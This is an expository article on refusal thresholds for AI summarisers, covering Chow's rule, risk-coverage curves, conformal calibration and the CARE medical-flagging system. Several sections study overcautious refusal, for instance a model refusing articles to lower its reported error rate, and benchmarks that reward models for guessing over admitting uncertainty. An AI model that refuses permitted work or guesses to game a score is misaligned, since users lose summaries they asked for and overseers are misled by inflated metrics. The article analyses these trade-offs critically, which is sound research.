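A summariser can withhold useful content by refusing too readily or mislead readers by answering too readily. Which fault is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. A short calculation converts these harms into a threshold for refusing.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and a refusal earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average value is:

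value of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Answering beats refusing when this is above zero, which happens when:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good (*c* = 4), the threshold is 0.8. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.5 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.5. The threshold is 0.5 when *c* is 1 and 0.9 when *c* is 9.

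Researchers call this Chow's rule, after *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition. Chow's version is usually written with costs only. A right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and a refusal costs something in between, so the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the cost of refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a refusal cost of 0.2 as an example, which again makes the threshold 0.8. The decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so the system should answer at both 0.88 and 0.96.

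A summariser needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A summariser could also use separate thresholds. For example, if its checker tends to be overconfident about numbers, the developer could require a higher score for claims that contain them.

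### When refusing has a cost

A refusal can also do harm. If it costs *r* points, answering is better when:

*p* > (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*)

With *c* at 4, a refusal penalty *r* of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.6. If refusing is as bad as being wrong, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. A refusal can also be useful, for instance if it tells the user which document is missing and where to get it. If that is worth half a point, *r* is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.9.

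A refusal harms some users more than others. An Eastmere resident who is curious about last year's council decisions loses little if a summariser refuses, because they can ask the clerk instead, but a councillor who has to vote in ten minutes loses more. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for refusing vary from case to case.

Few developers could say exactly how much a wrong summary harms their users, but a rough estimate may be enough, because doubling *c* from 4 to 8 raises the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.89.

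### The risk–coverage curve

A summariser normally has a confidence score for each request, not an exact probability. To compare thresholds, developers sort labelled examples by score and calculate the answer rate and selective risk at each threshold. Plotting selective risk against the answer rate, or "coverage", gives a risk–coverage curve.

This table shows an invented system that receives 1,000 requests and answers the highest-scoring ones first. The last three columns give its total points when refusals are worth 0.

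| Requests answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Points, *c* = 1 | Points, *c* = 4 | Points, *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 196 | 190 | 180 |
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 384 | 360 | 320 |
| 600 | 24 | 4% | 552 | 480 | 360 |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 640 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 600 | 0 | −1,000 |

A plot of selective risk against answer rate starts near zero and gets steeper as the answer rate rises. A score unrelated to correctness would give a flat line at 20%. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero until the system had answered all 800 requests it could get right.

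With *c* at 4, the system does best by answering 600 requests. If it answered another 200, only 144 of those answers, or 72%, would be right, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Chow's rule applies to each request rather than to the average, so the system should refuse these 200 even though 90% of all 800 answers would be right.

The curve also helps compare systems. In fact-checking tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model reached a definite verdict on 203 of 300 claims and was right on 153 of them. A 27-billion-parameter model reached a verdict on only 146 and was right on 118. If "not enough information" counts as a refusal worth 0, the smaller model scores higher when *c* is below about 1.6, and the larger one scores higher when *c* is above that. The difference in accuracy (75% versus 81%) could be due to chance, but even if these figures were exact, the best choice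 of model would depend on how heavily errors are penalised.

Refusing reduces errors less when the score used to decide when to refuse is poor at detecting wrong answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time appears certain. With one 8-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy and similar measures couldn't bring the error rate on biomedical questions down to 15% unless the system refused nearly everything. Adding a small classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, lowered the error rate the system could reach without refusing that often.

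A model's own wording is an even weaker guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These figures imply that withholding every hedged answer would have reduced the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

### Whole summaries and single claims

To apply Chow's rule to a summary, a developer has to decide whether the whole summary or each claim counts as one answer. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being supported, and errors are independent. The chance that every claim is supported is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With *c* at 4, the threshold for answering is 80%, so the summariser would withhold the summary if it counts as one answer, but would keep all 20 claims if each counts separately.

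The two rules make different assumptions about harm. Under the whole-summary rule, one unsupported claim makes the other 19 worthless, and a second one does no further harm. That rule may suit a short statement that a company publishes under its own name. Under the claim-level rule, each supported claim is useful by itself and each unsupported one does separate harm. The summary would contain 0.4 unsupported claims on average, which seems acceptable for a resident who wants to know what the council has been doing.

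The whole-summary rule favours short summaries, so the summariser could get its 20-claim summary accepted by dropping nine claims at random. This would reduce content coverage without making any remaining claim more reliable. To keep all 20 claims, the summariser would need to raise each claim's chance of being faithful to 98.9%.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, argue that withholding a long text entirely is too restrictive, because even a single sentence can mix claims the model is sure of with claims it is unsure of. They measure risk as the share of claims that are unsupported, and coverage as the share of the original information that remains.

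The claim-level rule is more useful when confidence varies between claims. If 19 claims each have a 99% chance of being supported and one has a 60% chance, the whole summary has a 50% chance of being free of errors. Removing the doubtful claim raises that to 83%, so the rest would pass even the whole-summary rule.

Developers can also set different penalties for different claims. In the Eastmere summary, *c* might be 9 for the claim about the buses, which makes the threshold 0.9, and 1 for the remark about lead, which makes it 0.5.

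### Why a minimum share of documents is a poor rule

A summariser can refuse whenever less than a fixed share of the documents, such as 80%, is available. This policy is easy to explain and program, but the share of documents available is a poor predictor of whether the summary will be right.

The rule is too lenient when the missing fifth contains the decisive fact. In the Westbridge task, the user could read five of six documents (83%), but the sixth reversed the recommendation. The rule is too strict when the missing documents repeat the available ones. If ten newspapers print the same press release and the summariser has only one of them, its evidence coverage is 10%, but the other nine would add nothing.

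Pavlíček and colleagues made two packets of passages for each claim, one with the evidence that fact-checkers had used and one with only passages written for other claims. Both packets had the same number of passages, so a rule that counted documents would have treated them alike. The language models mostly treated them differently. The two judges tested with both packets reached a verdict on 68% and 49% of claims when they had the evidence, whereas the systems tested without it did so on 7% to 14%.

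A better rule would use the chance that the missing documents would change the answer. Call this *m*, and let *a* be the chance that the answer is right if the missing documents change nothing. Then, roughly:

chance of being right = *a* × (1 − *m*)

If *a* is 95% and the threshold is 80%, the summariser should answer when *m* is below about 16%. For the repeated press release, *m* might be 1%, so the chance of being right is 94% and it should answer. For a business deal with no information about liabilities, *m* might be 30%, which lowers the chance to about 67%, so it should refuse.

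Developers could estimate *m* from past requests for which they had every document. They would hide one document, produce the summary again and have someone check whether its main conclusions had changed. If hiding the liability annex changed the conclusion in 60 of 200 past deals, *m* would be about 30% for that kind of document. This works only for kinds of document developers know about and have seen often enough.

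The estimate can also differ for each claim. Under the 80% rule, a summariser with minutes from three of the four council meetings refuses the whole request. But the missing minutes probably wouldn't change what it can say about the other three meetings, unless the council used the fourth to reverse an earlier decision. They would very likely change a statement about everything the council decided that year, so the summariser should withhold only that claim.

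A fixed minimum is still reasonable as a check for technical faults. A program that loads 2 files out of 40 has probably failed and should stop, with no need to estimate *m*. A minimum is also reasonable when a legal or professional rule requires a complete file. It makes sense for interchangeable documents too, such as customer reviews, but there the number usually matters more than the share. A random sample of 400 reviews gives the proportion of satisfied customers to within about 5 percentage points, even if there are 10,000 reviews and evidence coverage is only 4%. For a business deal, a list of required documents would be safer than any percentage.

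### Lowering an error rate by refusing

Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and 60 of the summaries are bad, an error rate of 6%. Its developer then makes it refuse 100 of those articles, including 30 it had summarised badly. The error rate falls to 3.3% (30 of 900), although the model doesn't summarise any article better than before.

| Way of scoring | Answers all 1,000 | Refuses 100 |
|---|---|---|
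| Error rate, refusals left out | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Failure rate, refusals count as failures | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| Points, *c* = 1, refusals worth 0 | 880 | 840 |
| Points, *c* = 4, refusals worth 0 | 700 | 750 |

The refusals removed 30 bad summaries and 70 good ones. Users gain from this only if the harm from a bad summary is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the benefit of a good one. If each refusal also subtracts half a point, the advantage at *c* = 4 disappears.

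The model deserves some credit for choosing which articles to refuse. If it had refused 100 at random, it would have avoided only about 6 bad summaries, and its error rate would have stayed at 6%. But a test that leaves out refusals gives this skill too much credit, and a model that summarised only the ten easiest articles might have an error rate of 0%. Vectara reports an answer rate beside its hallucination rate, which reveals cases this extreme, but readers who look only at the ranking can still miss milder ones. Comparing two models on the articles that both summarised would show whether one writes more faithful summaries.

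The argument for counting refusals as failures is that the user asked for a summary and didn't get one. Most articles in such tests can be summarised, so refusing them is usually a fault. FACTS Grounding similarly fails responses that don't answer the request.

One objection is that this scoring treats an honest refusal as no better than an invented summary. It also penalises a model for rightly refusing an article that is unreadable or cut off after the headline. A fairer test would penalise an unnecessary refusal less than an unfaithful summary and give credit for a necessary refusal. People would first have to label which articles can be summarised, and the organisers would have to choose and publish the penalties.

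Methods that learn a threshold have the same problem. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, define selective risk in a way that lets a system meet its error target by refusing everything, so they also penalise refusals during learning. With a target error rate of 10% and their weighting parameter set to 10, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.18 for a refusal and 0.91 for a wrong answer. The system minimises its expected loss by answering when its chance of being right exceeds 80%, the same threshold as under Chow's rule with *c* at 4.

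### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests of language models make the opposite mistake and reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both wrong answers and refusals score 0, then *c* and the threshold are both 0, and guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other widely used tests, including the mathematics test GSM8K.

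Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may choose a version that guesses over one that admits uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns of this table apply the points system to the paper's results.

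| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% | −4.8 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from refusing to answer.

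In the same study, four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each question twice and refused if their two answers disagreed. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Summarisation tests rarely score accuracy in this way, but the models that write summaries have been through the same kind of selection. A model that learned to answer every exam question, even by guessing, could plausibly also guess at what a missing document says, though neither study by Kalai and colleagues tested summaries.

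### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers and explain this in the instructions, so students can decide when to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models by putting the scoring rule in the prompt. In their 2026 tests, the four models refused more often as the penalty rose. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

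Other models hardly responded to the penalties at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult exam questions, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with Chow's rule, applied to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten scores. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. No score reached zero, because the models were far too confident.

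A model may also refuse more often without adjusting to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they refused 20% of the time. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the refusal rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

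Moon recommends reporting how often a model refuses, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers. By the last measure, the instruction in Mohammadi's pilot study made models refuse selectively, because they still answered almost every question that their source covered.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon used labelled answers to convert the models' confidence into probabilities, and the software showed only the answers whose probability met the threshold. The answer rate then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when the labelled answers came from one set of trivia questions and the test used another set about more obscure subjects, the software showed too many wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than refusing everything. A developer who calibrates a summariser on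 news articles could have the same problem with council minutes.

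## Setting thresholds with statistical guarantees

Conformal calibration works with any score, unlike Chow's rule, which needs accurate probabilities. The developer collects labelled examples like those the system will process, measures the error at each possible threshold, and picks one that keeps the average error on new examples below a chosen limit, α.

The method sets a threshold by ranking labelled summaries. Suppose a system flags every summary sentence whose support score is at or below a threshold, and a developer has 99 summaries with labelled sentences. For each summary, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have flagged all its unsupported sentences, then sorts these 99 numbers. The number for a new summary from the same population is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order. If the developer uses the 90th smallest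 of the 99 numbers as the threshold, the new summary's number will be at or below it with a probability of at least 90%, so the probability that the system misses an unsupported sentence in that summary is at most 10%.

In general, with *n* labelled examples, the threshold is the *k*th smallest number, where:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With only eight examples and a limit of 10%, *k* would be 9. There is no ninth number, so the developer needs at least one more example.

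The argument assumes that the labelled examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The argument holds even if the score is useless, but the threshold will then be so high that the system flags nearly everything.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this idea to text a language model has already written. Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those with low scores. This works because a less specific answer is harder to get wrong. For example, if Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "in Kentucky" is also correct.

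For each calibration example, the developer finds the threshold beyond which every remaining claim is correct, then uses the rank formula to choose one threshold for all future answers. With probability at least 1 − α, a new answer will contain no wrong claims once the developer removes the claims that fail this threshold. An empty answer counts as correct, so a suitable threshold always exists.

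With GPT-4, the method raised the share of entirely correct answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It kept most of the claims in each case. These tests measured whether claims were true, but the proof holds for any consistent definition of support, including support by a source.

The guarantee counts an answer with one wrong claim among forty as a failure. The method also assesses each claim separately, although claims can depend on each other. Suppose a summary gives the cost of the Eastmere pipes as £400,000, then says that the county will "therefore" pay £200,000. If the system removes the first claim, the "therefore" no longer refers to anything. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to dependent claims by keeping a claim only if the claims it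 depends on are also kept. This requires a graph of which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

### Bounding an average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the yes-or-no failure with a loss, a number that can record how bad each output is. For a summary, the loss might be the share of important facts that it omits. The developer chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

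*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed average loss + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

*B* is the largest loss an example can have, which is 1 when the loss is a share. The second term counts the next, unseen example as having this maximum loss.

If the developer could see the new example too, and chose the least cautious threshold with an average loss of at most α over all *n* + 1 examples, the new example's expected loss would also be at most α, because each example is equally likely to be the new one. In reality the developer can't see it and assumes it has the largest possible loss, so the threshold they choose is at least as cautious. The rule therefore still keeps the expected loss at or below α, as long as extra caution never increases the loss.

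The limit applies to the average over many calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that marks growths in medical images to miss, on average, at most 10% of a growth. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have gone over 10%.

A stricter threshold can increase some losses, including the share of a summary's remaining claims that are unsupported. If one of a summary's ten claims is unsupported, the share is 10%, but a stricter threshold that removes five supported claims raises it to 20%. Selective risk has the same problem, because a stricter threshold may turn away requests the system would have answered correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such losses the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. They suggest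 assigning each threshold the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one, though this is useful only if the loss rarely rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the limit can hold more generally if the choice of threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one example has little effect.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, bound the accuracy of the answers a model gives. They set the threshold for a chosen answer rate, then calculate how many of the correct calibration answers it keeps. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and a threshold that lets it answer only 500 of the questions keeps 420 of those correct answers. The bound on the accuracy of the answers it gives is then about 84%. The formula treats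 the 60% accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's exact accuracy, so with a small calibration set the result is closer to an estimate than a strict guarantee. Across six datasets, the method's answers were correct 75% of the time on average, so a system can have a valid bound and still give many wrong answers.

### Keeping the important sentences

Calibration can also limit omissions. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for extractive summaries. A model scores each source sentence for importance, and the summary keeps every sentence scoring at or above a threshold. The user chooses α and β, and calibration sets the threshold so that at least a share 1 − α of summaries keep at least a share β of the source's important sentences.

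For each labelled document, the developer finds the highest threshold that would still keep the share β. The developer then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position α × (*n* + 1), rounded down. This is near the low end of the list because a low threshold is the cautious choice here. With 100 documents and α at 0.2, it is the 20th lowest.

Kuwahara and colleagues calibrated on 100 documents per dataset, and average results matched the theory. They report that 50 documents gave comparable results. Different users can calibrate the same system differently. For example, a doctor and a hospital administrator could each get their own threshold by marking the sentences they consider important in the same patient notes.

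The main drawback is that the summaries stay long. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores allowed the system to remove only 37% of the sentences in transcripts of company earnings calls, although annotators considered just 10% important. A typical transcript of 46 sentences would shrink to about 29. The system removed 49% of the sentences in customer-service conversations and 26% in news articles. These models didn't reliably rank important sentences above the rest, so the system had to keep many unimportant ones to be safe.

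Asking a model directly for summaries gives shorter ones but doesn't reliably keep what the user wants. GPT-4o mini, told to keep a given share of the important information, did so in only 55% to 70% of its summaries, even with ten examples in the prompt. Having it rewrite the calibrated extract worked much better and gave summaries about as short as the direct ones. The rewrite has no guarantee, however, because the model may drop or change something in the extract.

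### Flagging unsupported sentences in medical summaries

CARE, the system Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, puts red flags on summary sentences that may be unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. It leaves the summary unchanged.

To score a summary sentence, GPT-5-mini rates it five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and CARE flags the sentence if their average is at or below the threshold. GPT-5, a more expensive model, provides the labels for calibration. A document has a loss of 1 if CARE fails to flag any of its unsupported sentences, and 0 otherwise. The threshold has to satisfy the rule from conformal risk control:

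*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed risk + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Most of the datasets had 350 calibration documents, and α was 0.15. If *m* of those documents contain a missed unsupported sentence, the observed risk is *m*/350 and the left-hand side simplifies to (*m* + 1)/351. This is at most 0.15 when *m* is 51 or less, since 52 would give 53/351, or about 0.151. CARE therefore uses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while missing an unsupported sentence in at most 51 of the 350 documents.

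In one example, a 58-year-old man tells his doctor that he became short of breath while playing tennis. The summary of their conversation has 33 sentences, two of which are unsupported. One says that his blood pressure should be monitored and any changes reported, and the other says that a nurse will come in to go through his medications. At a threshold of 0.70, CARE flags both, along with four supported sentences.

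Bedi and colleagues also calibrated a system to meet the same limit by refusing whole summaries. One version refuses a summary if its lowest sentence score falls below a threshold, and the other uses the average sentence score instead. The table gives averages over 100 random divisions of each dataset.

| Source | Summaries with a missed unsupported sentence | Summary sentences flagged | Summaries refused, lowest score | Summaries refused, average score |
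|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's conversation | 12.2% | 13.7% | 83.6% | 59.3% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 12.5% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 68.1% | 28.7% |
| All notes from an admission | 12.8% | 22.6% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| Biomedical article | 6.8% | 7.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |

Flagging marked 8% to 24% of sentences, while refusing summaries by their lowest score rejected 28% to 84% of them. Some of these refusals are unavoidable. If about 70% of the conversation summaries contain an error, as the sentence error rate suggests, even a perfect detector would have to refuse 55% of all summaries to reduce the faulty ones released to 15% of the total. But the lowest-score rule also refused 6% to 73% of error-free summaries, depending on the dataset. Flagging is less wasteful, provided that someone checks the flags.

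The workload depends heavily on which model wrote the summary. The figures in the table are for Llama-3.3-70B. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries of conversations and hospital stays, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences to meet the same limit. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge rates more sentences in these summaries as only partly supported. The range of 8% to 24% is therefore probably too low for a hospital using a newer summariser.

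A weak judge also increases the workload. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers, met the target on two datasets only because CARE flagged every sentence. With AlignScore as the judge, CARE had to flag 66% of the sentences in conversation summaries, compared with 13.7% with GPT-5-mini. Without calibration, the usual threshold of 0.5 exceeded the 15% limit in five of seven tests, by up to 4.6 percentage points.

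### Why omissions need two thresholds

To find omissions, CARE shows the clinician a source sentence only if it passes a threshold for importance and another for being missing from the summary. The loss is the share of a document's true omissions that CARE doesn't show, so failing to show one of twenty gives a loss of 0.05.

Calibrating these thresholds separately can break the guarantee. Suppose a developer sets the importance threshold so that the system shows 88 of every 100 omissions. At that setting, it also shows many sentences that the summary already covers, so the developer adds a filter to hide them. If the filter wrongly hides 20 of the 88 omissions, the system misses 32 in total instead of the 12 that the calibration allowed for. When Bedi and colleagues added such a filter after calibrating only for importance, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%,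 depending on the dataset.

Trying every pair of thresholds and picking the best creates another problem. CARE considers 441 pairs, and some will do well on the calibration documents by luck. It therefore uses a method called Learn-Then-Test, which treats each pair as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before looking at the results, the developer puts the pairs in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences.
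2. For each pair in turn, a statistical test asks how likely such good calibration results would be if the pair really missed more than 15% of omissions on average.
3. If the probability is at most 5%, the pair passes and the test moves on to the next. The process stops at the first failure.
4. CARE uses whichever of the passing pairs shows clinicians the fewest sentences.

With 95% confidence, every pair that passed misses at most 15% of omissions on average. This guarantee is stronger than the one for unsupported sentences, which holds only on average over calibrations.

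The test needs at least 19 documents. The best possible result is to miss nothing in any of them. If the true risk is 15%, the test puts the probability of that result at 0.85ⁿ for n documents. This is 4.6% for 19 documents, but 5.4% for 18, which is too high to pass. With fewer than 19, no pair can pass, so CARE shows the whole source. Labelling more than 19 documents reduces how much there is to read. For the conversations, which average about 52 sentences, CARE showed 34 sentences after calibration on 25 documents, 22 after 50 and 17 after 75.

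This table shows the results with the full calibration sets. The third column gives results for a method that calibrates a threshold for importance alone, with the same guarantee.

| Source | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences shown | Shown, importance alone | Documents with at least one omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's conversation | 5.7% | 29.3% | 57.3% | 11.9% |
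| Notes from a hospital stay | 10.4% | 62.0% | 76.1% | 63.0% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 2.0% | 26.4% | 61.8% | 2.6% |
| All notes from an admission | 9.1% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 93.6% |
| Biomedical article | 7.4% | 72.2% | 81.3% | 55.9% |

Using both thresholds reduces how much of the source has to be read on every dataset, most of all when sources are short. Simpler methods with the same guarantee did better in some cases. For the X-ray findings, setting the two thresholds separately, each with half of the allowed error, required reading only 15.4% of the source.

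For the three kinds of long document, a clinician would have to read 62% to 72% of the source. For a full hospital admission, that is about 236 of 359 sentences, and the summary would probably still lack something important. This would probably save little time compared with reading the notes. Scoring such an admission also costs about $0.87, compared with less than a cent for an X-ray report.

### What clinicians did with the flags

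Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews of summaries of conversations and hospital stays. In each one, they marked any important source content missing from the summary and edited the text. They could see CARE's flags in 37 reviews, chosen at random, but not in the other 38.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions brought to attention, by the clinician or CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
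| Omissions the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions CARE flagged | – | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose by about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). They found 22.3% of the omissions without help from a flag, so the flags didn't seem to stop them from looking elsewhere.

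The study provides no evidence that the flags made the final summaries better. When GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited versions, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without flags. Clinicians changed unsupported sentences about as often when CARE hadn't flagged them (58%) as when it had (51%). By GPT-5's labels, only 17.7% of the omission flags marked a true omission, compared with 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the current one might do better or worse.

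### Where the guarantees weaken

A limit on the average miss rate allows much higher rates on some documents. CARE missed only 5.7% of omissions on average, but in about one conversation in twenty it missed at least half of them. The limit on missed unsupported sentences is also averaged over all summaries, including those with no errors to miss. If only 20% of a hospital's summaries contained an unsupported sentence, CARE could miss something in three quarters of those and still stay within 15% overall.

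The guarantees also apply only to errors as the labels define them. Bedi and colleagues applied the calibrated thresholds to the 46 documents that the two clinicians had labelled. CARE flagged 88% of the summary sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported, similar to its performance on GPT-5's labels. In conversations, however, it missed an average of 3.3% of omissions according to GPT-5's labels, 6.7% according to one clinician's and 21.0% according to the other's. There were only 15 conversations, but the last figure is well above the 15% limit.

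Label mistakes do the most damage when the judge makes the same mistakes as the labeller. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same family, so they may overlook the same errors. To test the effect of shared errors, the researchers changed some "unsupported" labels to "supported", mainly for sentences that the judge had scored as supported. After recalibration, CARE missed an unsupported sentence in 27% of the admission summaries, measured against the original labels. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid relying on a related model's labels, but would cost much more.

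Changes in the documents can also raise the error rate. When the researchers calibrated on the shorter admission records and tested on the longer ones, CARE missed an unsupported sentence in 17.5% of summaries, compared with 12.7% when they split the records randomly. The omission thresholds were more robust, because their stricter test had kept omissions well below the limit. Bedi and colleagues applied each dataset's omission thresholds to the other four, and the average share missed stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 combinations and reached 15.5% in the other.

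### Unsupported citations that slip through

Systems such as OpenScholar and PaperQA2 answer questions by reading scientific papers and citing passages from them. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a bound on how many unsupported citations a checker lets through. They calibrated on human labels because automatic checkers disagree too much. On the same answers, five checkers' estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%.

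The calibration uses only citations that people have labelled unsupported. The developer sorts these citations' support scores from lowest to highest, takes the *k*th, with *k* from the same rank formula as before, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. This catches an unsupported citation with probability at least 1 − α. Unlike CARE's limit on missed unsupported sentences, this guarantee can't be met just because most citations are sound.

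Rounding *k* up from (*n* + 1) × (1 − α) matters when labels are scarce. With 25 calibration citations and a target of 90%, the threshold from this formula caught 92% of unsupported citations, while a threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores caught 85%. With 200 calibration citations, the two thresholds caught nearly the same share.

When calibration and test citations came from the same dataset, the method caught 90% of unsupported citations, as intended. At that threshold, it flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. But the unsupported citations in this dataset were easy to spot because Goo and colleagues had made them by pairing a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. These citations had an average support score of 0.20.

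Real mistakes are often subtler, because the cited passage is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. The researchers tried the same threshold on 71 such cases from another dataset, which had an average score of 0.50, and it caught only 37% of them. Recalibrating on these harder cases raised the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 and brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the system then flagged about 46% of all citations. The 71 cases were probably harder than most real mistakes, since the passages contradicted the claims while sharing their subject. The original threshold therefore probably catches between 37% and 90% of real mistakes.

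Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating for each new system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. However, this sample leaves out unsupported citations that scored too high to be flagged, which the threshold needs to catch. A random sample would avoid this bias but take far more work. If 3% of a system's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 6,700 citations to find 200 unsupported ones.

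## Deleting, generalising or flagging unsupported claims

Once a checker has marked a claim as doubtful, the summariser has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the Eastmere article says that work on the pipes will begin in March, but the summary says "Work will begin on 3 March". The article doesn't support the day. A summariser could treat this claim in four ways.

| Treatment | What the resident reads | Gain | Loss |
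|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing about the start | No risk of a wrong date | The month as well, and any sign that something is gone |
| Generalise it | "Work will begin in March." | The part that the article supports | Any sign that the day is unknown |
| Flag it | "Work will begin on 3 March (not confirmed by the article)." | A detail to check, which may be right | Time, and accuracy if they remember the date but forget the flag |
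| State what is missing | "The article doesn't say on which day work will begin." | A reason to ask the council | The month, unless the summary gives it separately |

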